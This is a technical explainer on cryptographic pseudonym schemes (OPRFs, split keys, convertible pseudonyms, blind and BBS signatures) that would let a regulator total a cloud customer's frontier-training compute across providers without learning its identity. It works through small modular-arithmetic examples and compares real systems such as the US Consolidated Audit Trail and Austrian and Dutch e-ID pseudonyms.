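The commitment is a public key, which the issuer computes from a number that everyone knows. If that number is 2, the public key is 2^7 = 13. When A sends 18 and receives 6, the issuer has to show that the exponent that turns 2 into 13 also turns 18 into 6, without revealing that the exponent is 7:

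1. The issuer picks a random number, say 5, and computes 2^5 = 9 and 18^5 = 3.
2. It hashes these two results together with the public key and the values exchanged with A. The hash yields a number called the challenge, say 4.
3. It computes 5 − 4 × 7 = −23, which is 10 modulo 11, and sends A the challenge 4 and the response 10.
4. Provider A computes 2^10 × 13^4 = 9 and 18^10 × 6^4 = 3. It hashes these results with the other values and checks that the challenge comes out as 4.

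If the issuer had used the key 2 for A's request, it would have returned 18^2 = 2. The second calculation in step 4 would then give 18^10 × 2^4 = 6 instead of 3, and the hash would not match. The issuer cannot choose a convenient challenge, because the challenge depends on the numbers from step 1. The random 5 keeps A from solving for the key. A cheating issuer might pass the check by chance in this group of only eleven numbers, but the probability is negligible in the much larger groups used in practice.

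The published version also combines requests so that one proof covers a whole batch. Davidson and colleagues warned that no security analysis yet covered their verifiable protocol with batches or with several keys. A regulator that planned to change the key every period would need such an analysis first.

The proof works only if A, B and C all have the same public key, so the regulator should publish the key in one place. The proof also doesn't show that A entered the right identifier. An auditor could test that by picking customers from A's records, repeating the calculation, and comparing the results with the pseudonyms A reported.

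### Splitting the key

Even an issuer that cannot read requests knows the key, so it can compute the pseudonym of every company on the LEI list without contacting anyone. An issuer that obtained the regulator's file, or a regulator that obtained the key, could match the records to company names.

Several issuers can divide the key so that none of them holds all of it. Each picks a random number, and the key is the sum. Suppose three issuers pick 5, 9 and 4. The sum is 18, which is 7 modulo 11, so together they hold the key from the example, although none of them ever computes it. Provider A sends its blinded value, which also happens to be 18, to all three. Modulo 23, they return 18^5 = 3, 18^9 = 12 and 18^4 = 4. Provider A multiplies these to get 144, which is 6 modulo 23, the same value that a single issuer would have returned. It then removes the blind as before.

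This arrangement stops working when any one issuer is offline. Threshold secret sharing avoids that by letting, for example, any two of three issuers answer. It works because two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point. Suppose the key is 7, the value of the line 7 + 3x at x = 0. The three issuers receive the line's values modulo 11 at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. The first two shares give the key as 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11.

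The issuers don't have to reveal their shares to do that sum, because provider A can combine their answers instead. Working modulo 23, the first issuer returns 18^10 = 9 and the second returns 18^2 = 2. Provider A squares the 9 to get 12, then divides by 2 to get 6. One share alone is consistent with every possible key, so a thief who breaks into a single issuer learns nothing about the key.

Whoever drew the line in this small example knew the key at that moment. Issuers can avoid this by each drawing their own line and adding up the shares. Davidson and colleagues specify the protocol for a single key holder, so a regulator that wanted a split key would need an additional design and a separate security review. The benefit of splitting the key also depends on the issuers being independent of one another and of the regulator.

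### Limiting the number of queries

Even with the key split, Provider A can use the normal service to get the pseudonym of a company that is not its customer by submitting that company's LEI. The issuers cannot detect this because blinding hides the LEI from them. With enough requests, A could build a table matching every company to its pseudonym. Anyone who had that table and the regulator's file could identify the companies in the file.

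The issuers can count requests without reading them, so they can limit how many each provider makes. At 1,000 queries a day, one provider would need just over eight years to try 3 million LEIs, and ten providers together would need about ten months. The limit can be much lower, because a provider needs only one pseudonym per customer per reporting period. If A has a few hundred customers above the floor, 1,000 queries a year is enough, and trying the full list would take A about 3,000 years.

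The scheme protects customers less than these figures suggest, because an attacker rarely needs the full list. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and anyone who follows the industry can name most of them. A could test 50 likely candidates in a few minutes without exceeding either limit. Query limits therefore protect obscure customers much better than famous ones.

Comparing counts would help somewhat. The issuers know how many requests A made, and the regulator knows how many different pseudonyms A reported. If A made 350 requests and reported 300 customers, the regulator could ask about the other 50. A might explain some of them as corrected errors or as customers that did not reach the floor after all, so the rules would have to specify when providers may request a pseudonym and require them to record each request.

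Davidson and colleagues recommend rate limits and key changes for a different reason. Repeated queries can help an attacker find the key itself. The best known attack reduces the key's strength, in bits, by half the base-2 logarithm of the number of queries. Ten providers each making 1,000 queries a day for ten years would make 36.5 million queries, which would reduce the key's strength from 128 bits to about 115. No known computer could come close to breaking a key of that strength, so guessing is the more serious threat.

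Changing the key also helps against guessing if the issuers destroy the old one, because nobody can then test a new guess against old reports. The providers would still have the pseudonyms they had already requested, and the rules would have to specify when they must delete them.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

American regulators already use codes to link one customer's activity across many companies. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records customers' orders for US shares and listed options from placement until they are carried out or cancelled. The stock exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body own it jointly, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. Linking an investor's trades across three brokers is the same problem as linking a customer's compute use across three cloud providers.

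The CAT NMS Plan's *Reference Database Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026) describes how a tax number becomes a customer code. The broker applies SHA-256 to the number, including its hyphens, to get a 64-character string called a transformed identifier. It then sends one file to each of two isolated systems. The first file contains the transformed identifier and a record number. The second contains the same record number and account information, but no transformed identifier. The first system converts each transformed identifier into a random-looking customer code and passes the code and record number to the second, which attaches the code to the account. The same transformed identifier always produces the same code, whichever broker sent it, and brokers never see the code.

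The specification mentions no secret key for the broker's hash. A Social Security number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion, and a laptop computing a million hashes per second could try them all in about 17 minutes. The operator rejects a transformed identifier if the original number begins with 000 or 666, or has zeros in certain places. The hash does not show those digits, so the operator presumably compares it with precomputed hashes of the roughly 12 million forbidden numbers, and an attacker could do the same with the permitted ones.

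Cryptographically, CAT resembles the issuer that reads identifiers. Its privacy depends on keeping the two systems apart and controlling who can enter the system that holds the transformed identifiers. This would protect compute customers poorly, because they are companies and their identifiers are mostly public.

CAT offers more guidance on everyday record-keeping. A US taxpayer number always takes precedence. For foreign customers without one, the specification ranks the alternatives, with a national registration or tax number first and an LEI second for companies. When a customer's number changes, for instance after a merger, the broker files the old and new transformed identifiers together so that the history stays connected. If the old number was wrong, the broker files a correction that does not connect the two. A compute scheme would need both procedures, since a customer with a new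 LEI would otherwise appear as two customers. CAT can still give one foreign customer several codes, because firms that settle trades for other brokers may pass on whichever foreign identifier each broker supplied.

The audit trail originally required much more personal data. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) describes how the commission reduced that requirement, and the CAT NMS Plan specification records the latest change.

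| SEC decision | What brokers no longer have to report |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Social Security numbers, dates of birth (birth years remained) and account numbers |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and birth years of individuals with a US taxpayer number |
| January 2026 | Names, addresses and birth years of all other customers, including companies; readable employer identification numbers |
| March 2026 | Readable LEIs and the identifiers of unusually large traders |

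In 2025 the SEC reasoned that attackers had become more sophisticated and that regulators could get names from brokers instead. Each account has an identifier assigned by the broker, so a regulator that wants to know who is behind a customer code looks up the linked accounts and asks the broker. The January 2026 order also required the operator to delete the personal data it already held.

The central database still connects each customer code to accounts at different brokers, and through them to orders. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy*, the operator also keeps the transformed identifiers so that it can assign codes consistently. InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC* reports an industry association's complaint that the code itself gives every investor a permanent, searchable trading history, in a system built for at least 3,000 simultaneous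 users.

CAT's owners defended the code, arguing, according to the SEC order, that identifying one customer's activity across exchanges, brokers and accounts was one of the system's critical innovations. A trade group asked whether the separate customer database was still worth its cost, about $35.5 million in the 2025 budget. In April, the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) invited comments on wider changes to the system, partly for reasons of privacy and civil liberties.

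CAT is useful evidence for compute because a regulator with years of experience of such a system decided it could still link customers without a central store of their names. The regulator still has to trust CAT's operator, because an operator with the transformed identifiers can recover most of the tax numbers.

### Split keys in DNA screening

SecureDNA, a free service that checks orders for synthetic DNA, uses cryptography closer to what these pseudonyms need. A DNA supplier's software cuts the ordered sequence into short overlapping pieces, blinds each one, and sends it to several servers that hold shares of a key. The supplier combines their responses into keyed hashes, which the service compares with hashes of dangerous sequences made under the same key. This keeps the servers from seeing the customer's design and the supplier from getting a readable list of hazards.

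The published design checks each order against the list of hazards. It does not appear to link orders that one customer places with different suppliers, and a person who split a dangerous sequence among them would escape detection only if each piece were too short to recognise. SecureDNA is good evidence that companies can run an OPRF with a split key in ordinary business, but it is not a test of using the method to link customers.

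### The same pseudonym at every provider

Even with honest issuers, a split key and strict limits, A, B and C all hold the same pseudonym for the customer in the example. The regulator needs that match, but the providers can use it too. If A and B exchange lists of pseudonyms, each can look up the shared entries in its own records and learn which of its customers also rent from the other.

Two providers willing to break the rules could exchange names instead, but comparing pseudonyms is easier to do by accident or to excuse, because a list of random-looking codes seems harmless. An employee might send such a list to a contractor that also works for a competitor, or a thief might steal two lists and match them without knowing any names.

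A leak from the regulator would do more damage. Provider A knows which pseudonym belongs to which of its customers, so it could look up the example customer in the leaked file and see that the customer used 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP at B and 4.5 × 10^25 at C. It could do this without the key or any queries to the issuers. CAT reduces this risk by never giving brokers the final customer code, although a broker with a stolen copy of the database could still search for its own account identifiers. In the OPRF design, the provider computes the final code itself, so the only remedy is to give each provider a different code for the same customer.

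## A different pseudonym for each provider, converted for comparison

Suppose provider A knows the customer in the example as 18 and provider B knows them as 12. If the two companies exchange lists, deliberately or by accident, they find no shared entry. The regulator would find none either. The scheme therefore needs a converter, a party that translates one provider's pseudonym into another form without seeing the pseudonym or the result.

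*Privacy for Distributed Databases via (Un)linkable Pseudonyms* (2017) reworks a design that Camenisch and Lehmann first published in 2015. They wrote it for health and social security records, where a doctor, a laboratory and a hospital might each know a patient by a different code. In earlier systems, a central authority knew which codes belonged to the same person. Camenisch and Lehmann objected that such an authority could give false conversions between codes and exploit what it learned from conversion requests.

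### Converting a pseudonym without reading it

The converter holds a secret exponent for each provider. Each customer has a base value, and a provider's pseudonym for the customer is the base value raised to that provider's exponent. Take the same eleven powers of 4 modulo 23 as before, with a base value of 4. If A's exponent is 3 and B's is 5, the customer's pseudonym is 4^3 = 18 at A and 4^5 = 12 at B. (In the OPRF example, the providers chose 3 and 5 as temporary blinds. Here they are lasting secrets that only the converter knows.)

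To turn A's pseudonym into B's, the converter raises 18 to the power 5/3, which undoes the 3 and applies the 5. Modulo 11, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12 = 1. The exponent is therefore 5 × 4 = 20 = 9, and 18^9 = 12.

If A sent the number 18 unencrypted, the converter would see both pseudonyms. Lehmann's lecture slides, *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, show how to prevent this with ElGamal encryption, which lets anyone raise an encrypted number to a power without decrypting it. Suppose B's secret decryption key is 8 and its public key is 2^8 = 3.

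1. Provider A picks a random number, say 4, and computes 2^4 = 16 and 18 × 3^4 = 9. It sends the pair (16, 9) to the converter.
2. The converter raises both numbers to the power 9. It gets 16^9 = 8 and 9^9 = 2, and sends (8, 2) to B.
3. Provider B computes 8^8 = 4 and divides 2 by 4. The answer is 12, because 4 × 12 = 48 = 2.

The converter handles only encrypted numbers. Provider A picks a new random number for each request, so the converter cannot tell whether two requests concern the same customer. It does learn when A requests a conversion for B.

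To create pseudonyms, the 2015 design gave the converter each person's unique identifier. In a compute scheme, the converter could then list every customer's LEI and the providers that customer used, which would recreate the central list of identities. A compute scheme can avoid this by creating pseudonyms as in the OPRF. Provider A blinds the hashed LEI, the converter applies A's exponent, and A removes the blind.

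Separate exponents also make guessing less useful than under a single key, because A's requests produce only A's pseudonyms, which appear in nobody else's records.

### A regulator's pseudonym that expires

In medicine, the doctor and the hospital are supposed to exchange records. Competing cloud companies are not, so a converter for compute should refuse to translate A's pseudonyms into B's and convert only for the regulator. It can do this by choosing one more secret exponent for each reporting period. If that exponent is 10 and C's own exponent is 2, the three pseudonyms for the customer convert as follows:

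| Provider | Pseudonym | Conversion exponent, modulo 11 | Regulator's pseudonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4^3 = 18 | 10/3 = 7 | 18^7 = 6 |
| B | 4^5 = 12 | 10/5 = 2 | 12^2 = 6 |
| C | 4^2 = 16 | 10/2 = 5 | 16^5 = 6 |

At the end of the period, each provider encrypts its pseudonyms and FLOP figures with the regulator's public key and sends them to the converter. The converter changes the pseudonyms, shuffles the entries and forwards them to the regulator. The regulator decrypts three entries under the pseudonym 6, which total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The converter never sees the FLOP figures, and providers A, B and C don't learn the pseudonym 6.

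For the next period the converter picks a new exponent, say 9, and the customer's pseudonym becomes 4^9 = 13. Anyone who knows both exponents can link the old pseudonym, 6, to the new one, because 9/10 is 2 modulo 11 and 6^2 = 13. The old pseudonym therefore expires only when the converter destroys the old exponent.

Destroying each exponent as soon as its period ends would hide a training run that crosses into the next period. The overlapping periods described earlier are one solution. Alternatively, the converter could keep each exponent for 18 months after its period ends, the longest time that Seferis and Fist expect a developer to wait for a model. It could then translate both periods' pseudonyms into a temporary common form only if the regulator had grounds to suspect such a run. However, the converter would have to guard the old exponents during those 18 months.

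A leaked file would also be harder for A to search, because A knows the customer as 18 but the file lists it as 6. A could still recognise its own entry by its figure of 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and then read the entries from B and C under the same pseudonym.

Provider-specific pseudonyms are useful when the regulator stores the reports unlinked and asks for a match only when it needs one. If the regulator always links every report, they are unnecessary, because Provider A could encrypt the hashed LEI for the regulator and the converter could apply the period's exponent directly.

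### Keeping separate matches apart

A regulator that links records on request could still link customers across all the providers by combining small queries. Suppose the converter lets it match A's records with B's in March and B's with C's in June. If B's customer has the same pseudonym in both results, the regulator can also match A's records with C's, which nobody approved.

In Camenisch and Lehmann's design, converting a pseudonym from A to B and then from B to C gives the same result as converting it directly from A to C. The exponent from A to B is 9, and the exponent from B to C is 2/5, which is 7 modulo 11. Their product is 63, which is 8 modulo 11, the same as the exponent 2/3 from A to C. Lehmann presents this property as an advantage for an insurer that has to combine invoices from a doctor and a hospital.

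Non-transitive linkage means that matches from separate queries cannot be combined. Galindo and Verheul defined the property in *Pseudonymized Data Sharing*, for medical researchers who each hold a database under different pseudonyms. In their basic scheme, two colluding researchers with permission to match their databases could also translate the pseudonyms of people who appeared in only one. Galindo and Verheul prevented this with pairings, a more elaborate kind of group arithmetic. Even then, researchers who share their results can link anyone who appears in all three databases, and the customer in the example appears at all three providers.

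*ScrambleDB* (Lehmann, 2019) removes that exception by using a new key for each approved query. The converter picks a random exponent, converts the selected records with it, and never uses it again. If the March query uses 10 and the June query uses 9, the customer's pseudonym is 6 in the March result and 13 in the June result. The regulator cannot match the two by pseudonym, even though B's record is in both results.

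ScrambleDB also splits each record into items and stores each item under a different pseudonym. A regulator could hold FLOP totals, start times and network measurements in unlinked tables. It could match only the totals at first. When a total came close to the threshold and the regulator wanted to run Seferis and Fist's algorithm, it could request the rest.

The regulator, which receives the data, applies its own secret key to each converted pseudonym, so someone who steals the converter's keys and a copy of the regulator's file still cannot test guessed names against that file. But if the converter and the regulator worked together, they could test every LEI on the public list.

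The data in the entries may still link the results. If B reported 3.4817 × 10^25 FLOP for the customer, that number appears in both the March and June results and connects them. Lehmann warns that her scheme cannot prevent linkage through the data, and suggests making values less precise before they reach the converter. Rounding to the nearest 10^24 FLOP would change a three-provider total by at most 1.5 × 10^24, or 1.5 percent of the threshold. A regulator could probably accept that error, but so few customers use this much compute that a rounded figure may still be unique.

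### Assumptions and speed

The schemes require different levels of trust in the converter. According to Lehmann's slides, the 2015 design remains secure even if the converter is fully corrupt. The main proof for ScrambleDB assumes that all parties follow the protocol, although they may try to learn what they can from the messages they see. Lehmann left out stronger protection because it would require every party to prove that its inputs were well formed, slowing the scheme. Under a weaker guarantee, providers and regulators that don't follow the protocol still cannot obtain more pseudonyms or matches than the number of queries they make.

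That guarantee does not stop false data. An employee at A could file a false report that gives a well-known company an unusual FLOP figure. An accomplice at the regulator could then have that report matched with the other providers' records and use the figure to identify the company's pseudonym. Lehmann acknowledges an attack of this kind and relies on audits to catch it. For compute, an auditor could compare A's reports with its invoices.

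Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. For a table of 1,000 people with ten items each, Lehmann estimates that the party supplying the data would need 286 milliseconds, the converter 650 and the recipient 260. She calculated these times from published benchmarks for raising a number to a power, rather than measuring a running system. She used the faster of two benchmarks, 0.013 milliseconds per operation. At the slower one, 0.045 milliseconds, the converter would need about 2.3 seconds.

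The converter performs five such operations per record to match customers. If ten providers each reported 300 customers, it would perform 15,000 operations, which take about 0.7 seconds at the slower rate. Network delays and the time a person needs to approve a query would matter more. Cryspen's *Specifying Oblivious Pseudonymization* announces an executable specification of ScrambleDB, which programmers can run to check their own software. The specification is a step towards a working product, but it is not evidence that anyone uses one.

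*Group Signatures with Selective Linkability* (Garms and Lehmann, 2019) provides non-transitive linkage for signed data. A group signature proves that some member of a group signed a message, without showing which member. Each signature carries a pseudonym that nobody can link to another by default. The converter turns a selected batch of pseudonyms into a consistent form without learning which ones match. The security proof, like the OPRF's, assumes that finding exponents in large mathematical groups is hard.

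In a compute scheme, the group could consist of customers who have passed a KYC check. Each customer would sign its own usage reports, so a provider could not invent one. But *Selectively Linkable Group Signatures* (Fraser, Garms and Lehmann, 2021) explains that the 2019 scheme converts only the pseudonyms, not the signatures. A regulator that received only the converted batch could not check that the entries came from genuine members. The 2021 paper's version keeps the converted batch verifiable.

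*Double Blind Comparisons* (2011) describes a method that needs no converter. Two parties hold identifiers encrypted in different forms and can find out whether the identifiers match only if both cooperate. The method suits compute poorly because the providers already know their customers' identifiers, and they, rather than the regulator, would learn of the match. It also depends on a mathematical conjecture that the paper leaves unproven, and on a central authority that knows every identifier.

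### Letting customers audit conversions

Because the converter cannot see whose record it is converting, it cannot notify the customer. Camenisch and Lehmann addressed this in a second 2017 paper by adding a log that only the person concerned can read. Their design also lets users create their pseudonyms jointly with the converter, so the converter no longer learns their identifiers.

As Lehmann describes it, each user has a public key that anyone can disguise. Each of the user's pseudonyms comes with a differently disguised version of the key, so the keys do not link the records. When the converter handles a request, it uses the attached key to encrypt a short note, such as "provider A to regulator, 15 January", and posts the encrypted note on a public board. The user holds the one secret key that opens all of these notes.

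The converter files each note under a random tag that the user already knows, so the user does not have to try that key on every note on the board. The data holder adds the next tag in encrypted form. The user follows the chain from tag to tag and opens only its own notes.

A customer of A, B and C would normally find three notes per period. A fourth note, from a provider it had never used, would suggest that someone had rented compute in its name. A customer could also learn from the log that the regulator was investigating an unusual combination of its records. A regulator would probably want to delay such notes, and the rules would have to allow this delay for a limited time.

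Auditing requires more trust in the converter, because the security proof for this version assumes that the converter follows the protocol, whereas the 2015 design tolerates a corrupt converter. Lehmann puts the computing time at about 50 milliseconds per party for each conversion, so 3,000 reports would take each party at most two and a half minutes. Customers would also have to manage a secret key and take part when a provider first sets up their pseudonym. Someone would have to check that each customer entered its real identifier at that point, because the converter cannot see the identifier.

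### Austria's sector-specific identifiers

Austria has used different pseudonyms for different parts of government since its E-Government Act of 2004. *bPk#* (Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher, 2026) describes how the system works and what its central authority can see. The authority encrypts a person's number in the residents' register with a secret key, adds the public code of the sector, such as taxation, and hashes the result. The tax office and the health service therefore hold different identifiers for the same person and cannot match them on their own.

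If the tax office needs to send a file to another agency, the authority gives the tax office that agency's identifier for the person, encrypted so that only the receiving agency can decrypt it. This is like the conversion from A to B, except that the Austrian authority knows who the file is about.

The authority takes part whenever someone logs in with one of these identifiers, so it learns who uses which service, when and how often. It alone can link identifiers across sectors, and it can also reveal the person behind one, for example after fraud. Krenn and colleagues warn that an intruder with read-only access to its data could build detailed profiles of millions of people. An outage would also prevent public bodies from obtaining identifiers.

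An earlier Austrian citizen card let people compute their own identifiers but not prove them correct, so a service could not tell a real identifier from a random string. Krenn and colleagues propose that users compute their own pseudonyms and attach a proof of correctness to each. On mid-range hardware from 2022, their test software took under 5 milliseconds to create a pseudonym with its proof and under 10 to check it. The authority would still link identifiers across sectors and identify people where the law required it.

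Austria has run sector-specific pseudonyms for two decades, and the authority answers more than 2.5 billion queries a year, or about 80 per second. These pseudonyms identify citizens and residents. Private companies have been able to receive them since 2018 to recognise their own customers, but Krenn and colleagues describe no equivalent that identifies a company.

### The Dutch polymorphic pseudonyms

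The Netherlands wanted people to log in to public services through competing private companies. Each service had to recognise a user whichever login company they chose, but no two services were supposed to be able to compare their users. The Dutch e-ID programme's *Polymorphic Pseudonymization* (2014), a draft design, uses ElGamal encryption for this. A central pseudonym provider gives the login company an encrypted "polymorphic" pseudonym for each user. The login company cannot read this pseudonym, but can convert it into an encrypted pseudonym for a given service, which only that service can decrypt.

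The pseudonym provider sees the user's identity at registration and at periodic updates, but is not involved in individual logins. A separate authority creates all the parties' keys. The draft also includes an office that could, for criminal investigations, identify the person behind a pseudonym or find a known person's pseudonym at a given service. The programme left the legal controls for later but suggested court orders and independent audits.

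*The polymorphic eID scheme* (Verheul, 2019) describes pilots in 2016 that took a more centralised approach. A linking service stored each user's citizen service number and supplied it in encrypted form at every login. A privacy assessment found that the linking service could track which public services people used, and that nobody could log in to government services when the linking service was down.

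Verheul's redesign returns to polymorphic pseudonyms. The linking service handles the citizen number when a user activates a login method. After that, the login company transforms the pseudonym at each login. Intermediaries that pass messages between login companies and services see only encrypted identities. With a suitable national identity card, even the login company does not learn who the user is.

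The Dutch e-ID programme also proposed a safeguard that would suit a compute converter. Tamper-resistant hardware would hold the secret keys, number every operation and sign the result. An auditor could then compare the count with the list of approved queries and find unauthorised conversions.

The Dutch scheme starts from the citizen service number, which identifies a person, so it does not cover corporate customers either. The same arithmetic would work on an LEI, but neither country's system shows how to handle subsidiaries, resellers or shell companies.

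## Credentials signed blind and carried by the customer

Krenn and colleagues would let Austrians compute their own pseudonyms and prove them correct. Cloud customers could do the same. A customer would prove its identity once to an issuer, perhaps a government agency or an audit firm, and receive a credential, a digitally signed file that it can use with every provider. Providers A, B and C would check the signature with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer.

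Then only the issuer has to match the customer to an entity identifier. All three providers use the same file, so they cannot record the customer differently.

But an issuer that can read the credential it signs could later recognise it in the regulator's records and identify the customer. A blind signature prevents this because the signer cannot see the message it is signing.

### Signing a hidden message

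The cryptographer David Chaum invented blind signatures in the early 1980s for untraceable payments. He used RSA, a signature method whose security depends on large numbers being hard to factor. In this small example, all arithmetic is modulo 33, the signer's public exponent is 3, and its private exponent is 7. Raising any number to the power 3 and then to the power 7 gives the original number back.

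1. The customer wants a signature on the message 5. It picks the blind 2, computes 5 × 2^3 = 40, which is 7 modulo 33, and sends 7 to the signer.
2. The signer computes 7^7 = 28 and returns it.
3. The customer divides 28 by the blind and gets 14, the signature.
4. Anyone can check the signature with the public exponent, because 14^3 = 2,744, which is 5 modulo 33.

Signing turns 2^3 back into 2, so the signer returns 2 times the signature on 5, and the customer can divide by 2 to remove the blind. The signer has seen only the number 7, which the message 10 with the blind 16 would also have produced. So when the signer later sees the message 5 with its signature 14, it cannot tell which customer requested the signature.

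*RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) is the current specification (RFC 9474). Like the OPRF specification, it comes from a research group and is not formally a standard. Denis and colleagues cite a proof that a customer who has completed *n* signing sessions cannot end up with *n* + 1 signed messages, so an issuer can control how many credentials exist without reading any of them.

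According to the specification, an issuer with a maliciously constructed public key could learn something about a message that is easy to guess, such as an LEI. The recommended versions therefore put 32 random bytes in front of the message, so signing the same LEI twice gives two unrelated results. A repeatable version exists, and hashing its output together with the message gives an OPRF, but the specification allows this version only for messages that nobody can guess. A regulator that wants a repeatable code from an LEI should use the OPRF designed for that purpose.

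### One credential per customer

A customer could have the issuer sign a random number and use that number as its pseudonym. If it obtains three signed numbers, it can show a different one to each of A, B and C. The blinding that protects honest customers also stops the issuer from noticing that the three numbers belong to the same company.

Pseudonyms that customers make entirely by themselves have the same problem. *User-generated pseudonyms through Merkle trees* (Kermezis, Limniotis and Kolokotronis, 2021) describes codes that a person computes from several identifiers and a secret key. The person can prove that a given identifier went into a code, and can make any number of unlinkable codes by changing the key. This helps people prevent a hospital and a tax office from linking records about them, but a regulator could link a customer's codes only if the customer agreed.

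The issuer therefore has to give each entity only one credential. To enforce this, it must keep a list of the entities it has served. The list shows which entities hold credentials, but not whether they rent compute, how much they rent or from whom.

A single signed number would still be a poor credential, because provider A could copy the number and its signature and present them to B as its own. The number would also stay the same in every period unless the issuer signed a new one for each. A better credential contains a secret that the customer never shows.

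### From random bases to scope tags

*Pseudonym Systems* (Lysyanskaya, Rivest and colleagues, 1999) ties all of a user's pseudonyms to one master secret. The user, a person or a business, registers once with a certification authority, reveals its true identity and proves that it knows the secret. It then agrees on a random base with each organisation and raises that base to the power of the secret. The base and the result together are its pseudonym with that organisation.

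In the earlier group, the powers of 4 modulo 23, a customer whose secret is 6 and whose base is 4 at A and 9 at B has the pseudonyms (4, 2) and (9, 3), because 4^6 = 2 and 9^6 = 3. In a large group, nobody else could tell that both pairs were made with the same exponent. But the customer can prove it with the same kind of proof that the OPRF issuer used to show it had applied the right key. This lets the customer show B a credential it earned under its pseudonym at A.

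Random bases prevent a regulator from matching a customer's records across providers. If every provider had to use the base 4 for the current reporting period, the customer would appear as 2 at all of them. The parties can compute the base by hashing a name for the scope, such as "compute reports, 2027", so that no customer can choose its own base. The customer's code is then a scope tag, which stays the same within a scope but which nobody can link to the customer's tags in other scopes. If the next period's name hashes to 9, the customer's tag changes to 3.

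Scope tags are also harder to match to a company by guessing than pseudonyms computed from an LEI. The customer's secret is random, so a list of every LEI does not help anyone test which company is behind the tag 2. The issuer cannot compute the tag either, as long as it never learns the secret.

A version of this idea has been part of computer hardware for two decades. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) describes how a security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM) can prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. The user and the recipient of a signature decide together whether it should be linkable to another. The recipient can recognise the chip for as long as they keep using the same base, a value used to create the signature, so changing the base every day limits recognition to that day. An industry body, the Trusted Computing Group,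 adopted the scheme.

In *One TPM to Bind Them All* (2017), Camenisch, Chen and colleagues reported severe shortcomings in the TPM 2.0 interfaces for anonymous attestation. The published security proofs were wrong, and the interfaces exposed an operation on the chip's secret key that weakened the key's protection. They proposed repairs. A more basic problem for compute is that the chip's secret identifies a machine, and a company may own thousands of machines.

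### Proving that a tag is correct

A provider has to know that a tag comes from the secret in the credential. Otherwise the customer could raise the base to any number and appear as someone new. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) describes how to add scope tags, which it calls pseudonyms, to BBS signatures (named after the cryptographers Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham).

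The issuer signs a commitment, a number that fixes the customer's choice without revealing it. In the small group, with 2 and 3 as public numbers, issuing works like this:

1. The customer picks 4 as its part of the secret and 7 as a blind. It computes 2^4 × 3^7 = 9 and sends 9 to the issuer, with a proof that it knows the numbers inside.
2. The issuer picks 2 as its own part and computes 9 × 2^2 = 13. It signs 13 and returns the signature and the 2.
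3. The customer adds the two parts and gets 6, its secret. The signed number is indeed 2^6 × 3^7 = 13.

The issuer knows the 2 but not the 4. Because the issuer also contributes a part, a thief who steals the customer's part cannot use it to get a second credential that produces the same tags.

When the customer gives provider A the tag 2, it has to show that the secret inside 13 also turns the base 4 into 2. Exponents are modulo 11, as before:

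1. The customer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and computes 2^3 × 3^5 = 12 and 4^3 = 18.
2. It hashes these results with the tag and the other public values to get a challenge, say 2.
3. It computes 3 + 2 × 6 = 15 = 4 and 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 = 8, and sends A the responses 4 and 8.
4. Provider A checks that 2^4 × 3^8 equals 12 × 13^2 (both are 4) and that 4^4 equals 18 × 2^2 (both are 3). It also checks the hash.

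The response 4 appears in both equations, which ties the tag to the signed secret. If the customer had used the false tag 4^5 = 12, the right side of the second equation would have been 18 × 12^2 = 16 instead of 3.

In this simplified version, the number 13 would identify the customer in every period. A BBS credential avoids that with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the recipient that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The customer proves that it holds the issuer's signature on some secret and that the tag comes from that secret, without showing the signature or the 13. Two such proofs share only the tag, and they share it only if the scope is the same.

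A BBS signature can also cover several facts, such as the customer's LEI, its country and an expiry date. The customer can reveal some of them and keep the rest hidden.

A quantum computer able to find exponents could recover the secret from a tag and link the customer across scopes. To prevent this, Kalos and Bernstein put several secrets in the credential and combine them differently for each scope. They claim the tags stay unlinkable as long as there are more secrets than collected tags. Quarterly reports over ten years would produce 40 tags, so a customer would need 41 secrets. The issuer's signature fixes the number of secrets and the provider's check covers all of them, so a customer cannot create extra identities by leaving some out.

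These specifications are unfinished. Kalos and Bernstein issued the current draft on 29 June 2026, after the previous version lapsed in March, and it expires on 31 December unless they renew it. It still has "TODO" in place of much of the security analysis and the proof of its claim about quantum computers. The companion draft on issuing credentials blind, *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026), expires on 28 December. The underlying draft on BBS signatures was at revision 10 in June, with an expiry date of 12 July and no RFC number, according to Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) records. A regulator could run a trial with these specifications but should not yet write them into binding rules.

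### Choosing the scope

If the scope is the reporting period alone, the customer has the same tag at A, B and C. The regulator can add up the reports, but the providers can also compare their lists, as they could with OPRF pseudonyms. If the scope also includes the provider's name, the customer has a different tag at each provider, so neither the providers nor the regulator can match them up.

Kalos and Bernstein give an invented example close to the compute problem. A licensed company buys hazardous chemicals from several vendors under a different pseudonym at each, so the vendors cannot agree on prices or work out its proprietary formulas. The vendors report every purchase to a monitor, with the pseudonym and the scope. The company reveals the secret behind its pseudonyms only to the monitor, which uses it to link the purchases.

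In a compute scheme, the regulator would be the monitor. Suppose the providers' scopes hash to 4, 9 and 18:

| Provider | Base | Tag, with the secret 6 | FLOP reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4^6 = 2 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| B | 9 | 9^6 = 3 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| C | 18 | 18^6 = 8 | 4.5 × 10^25 |

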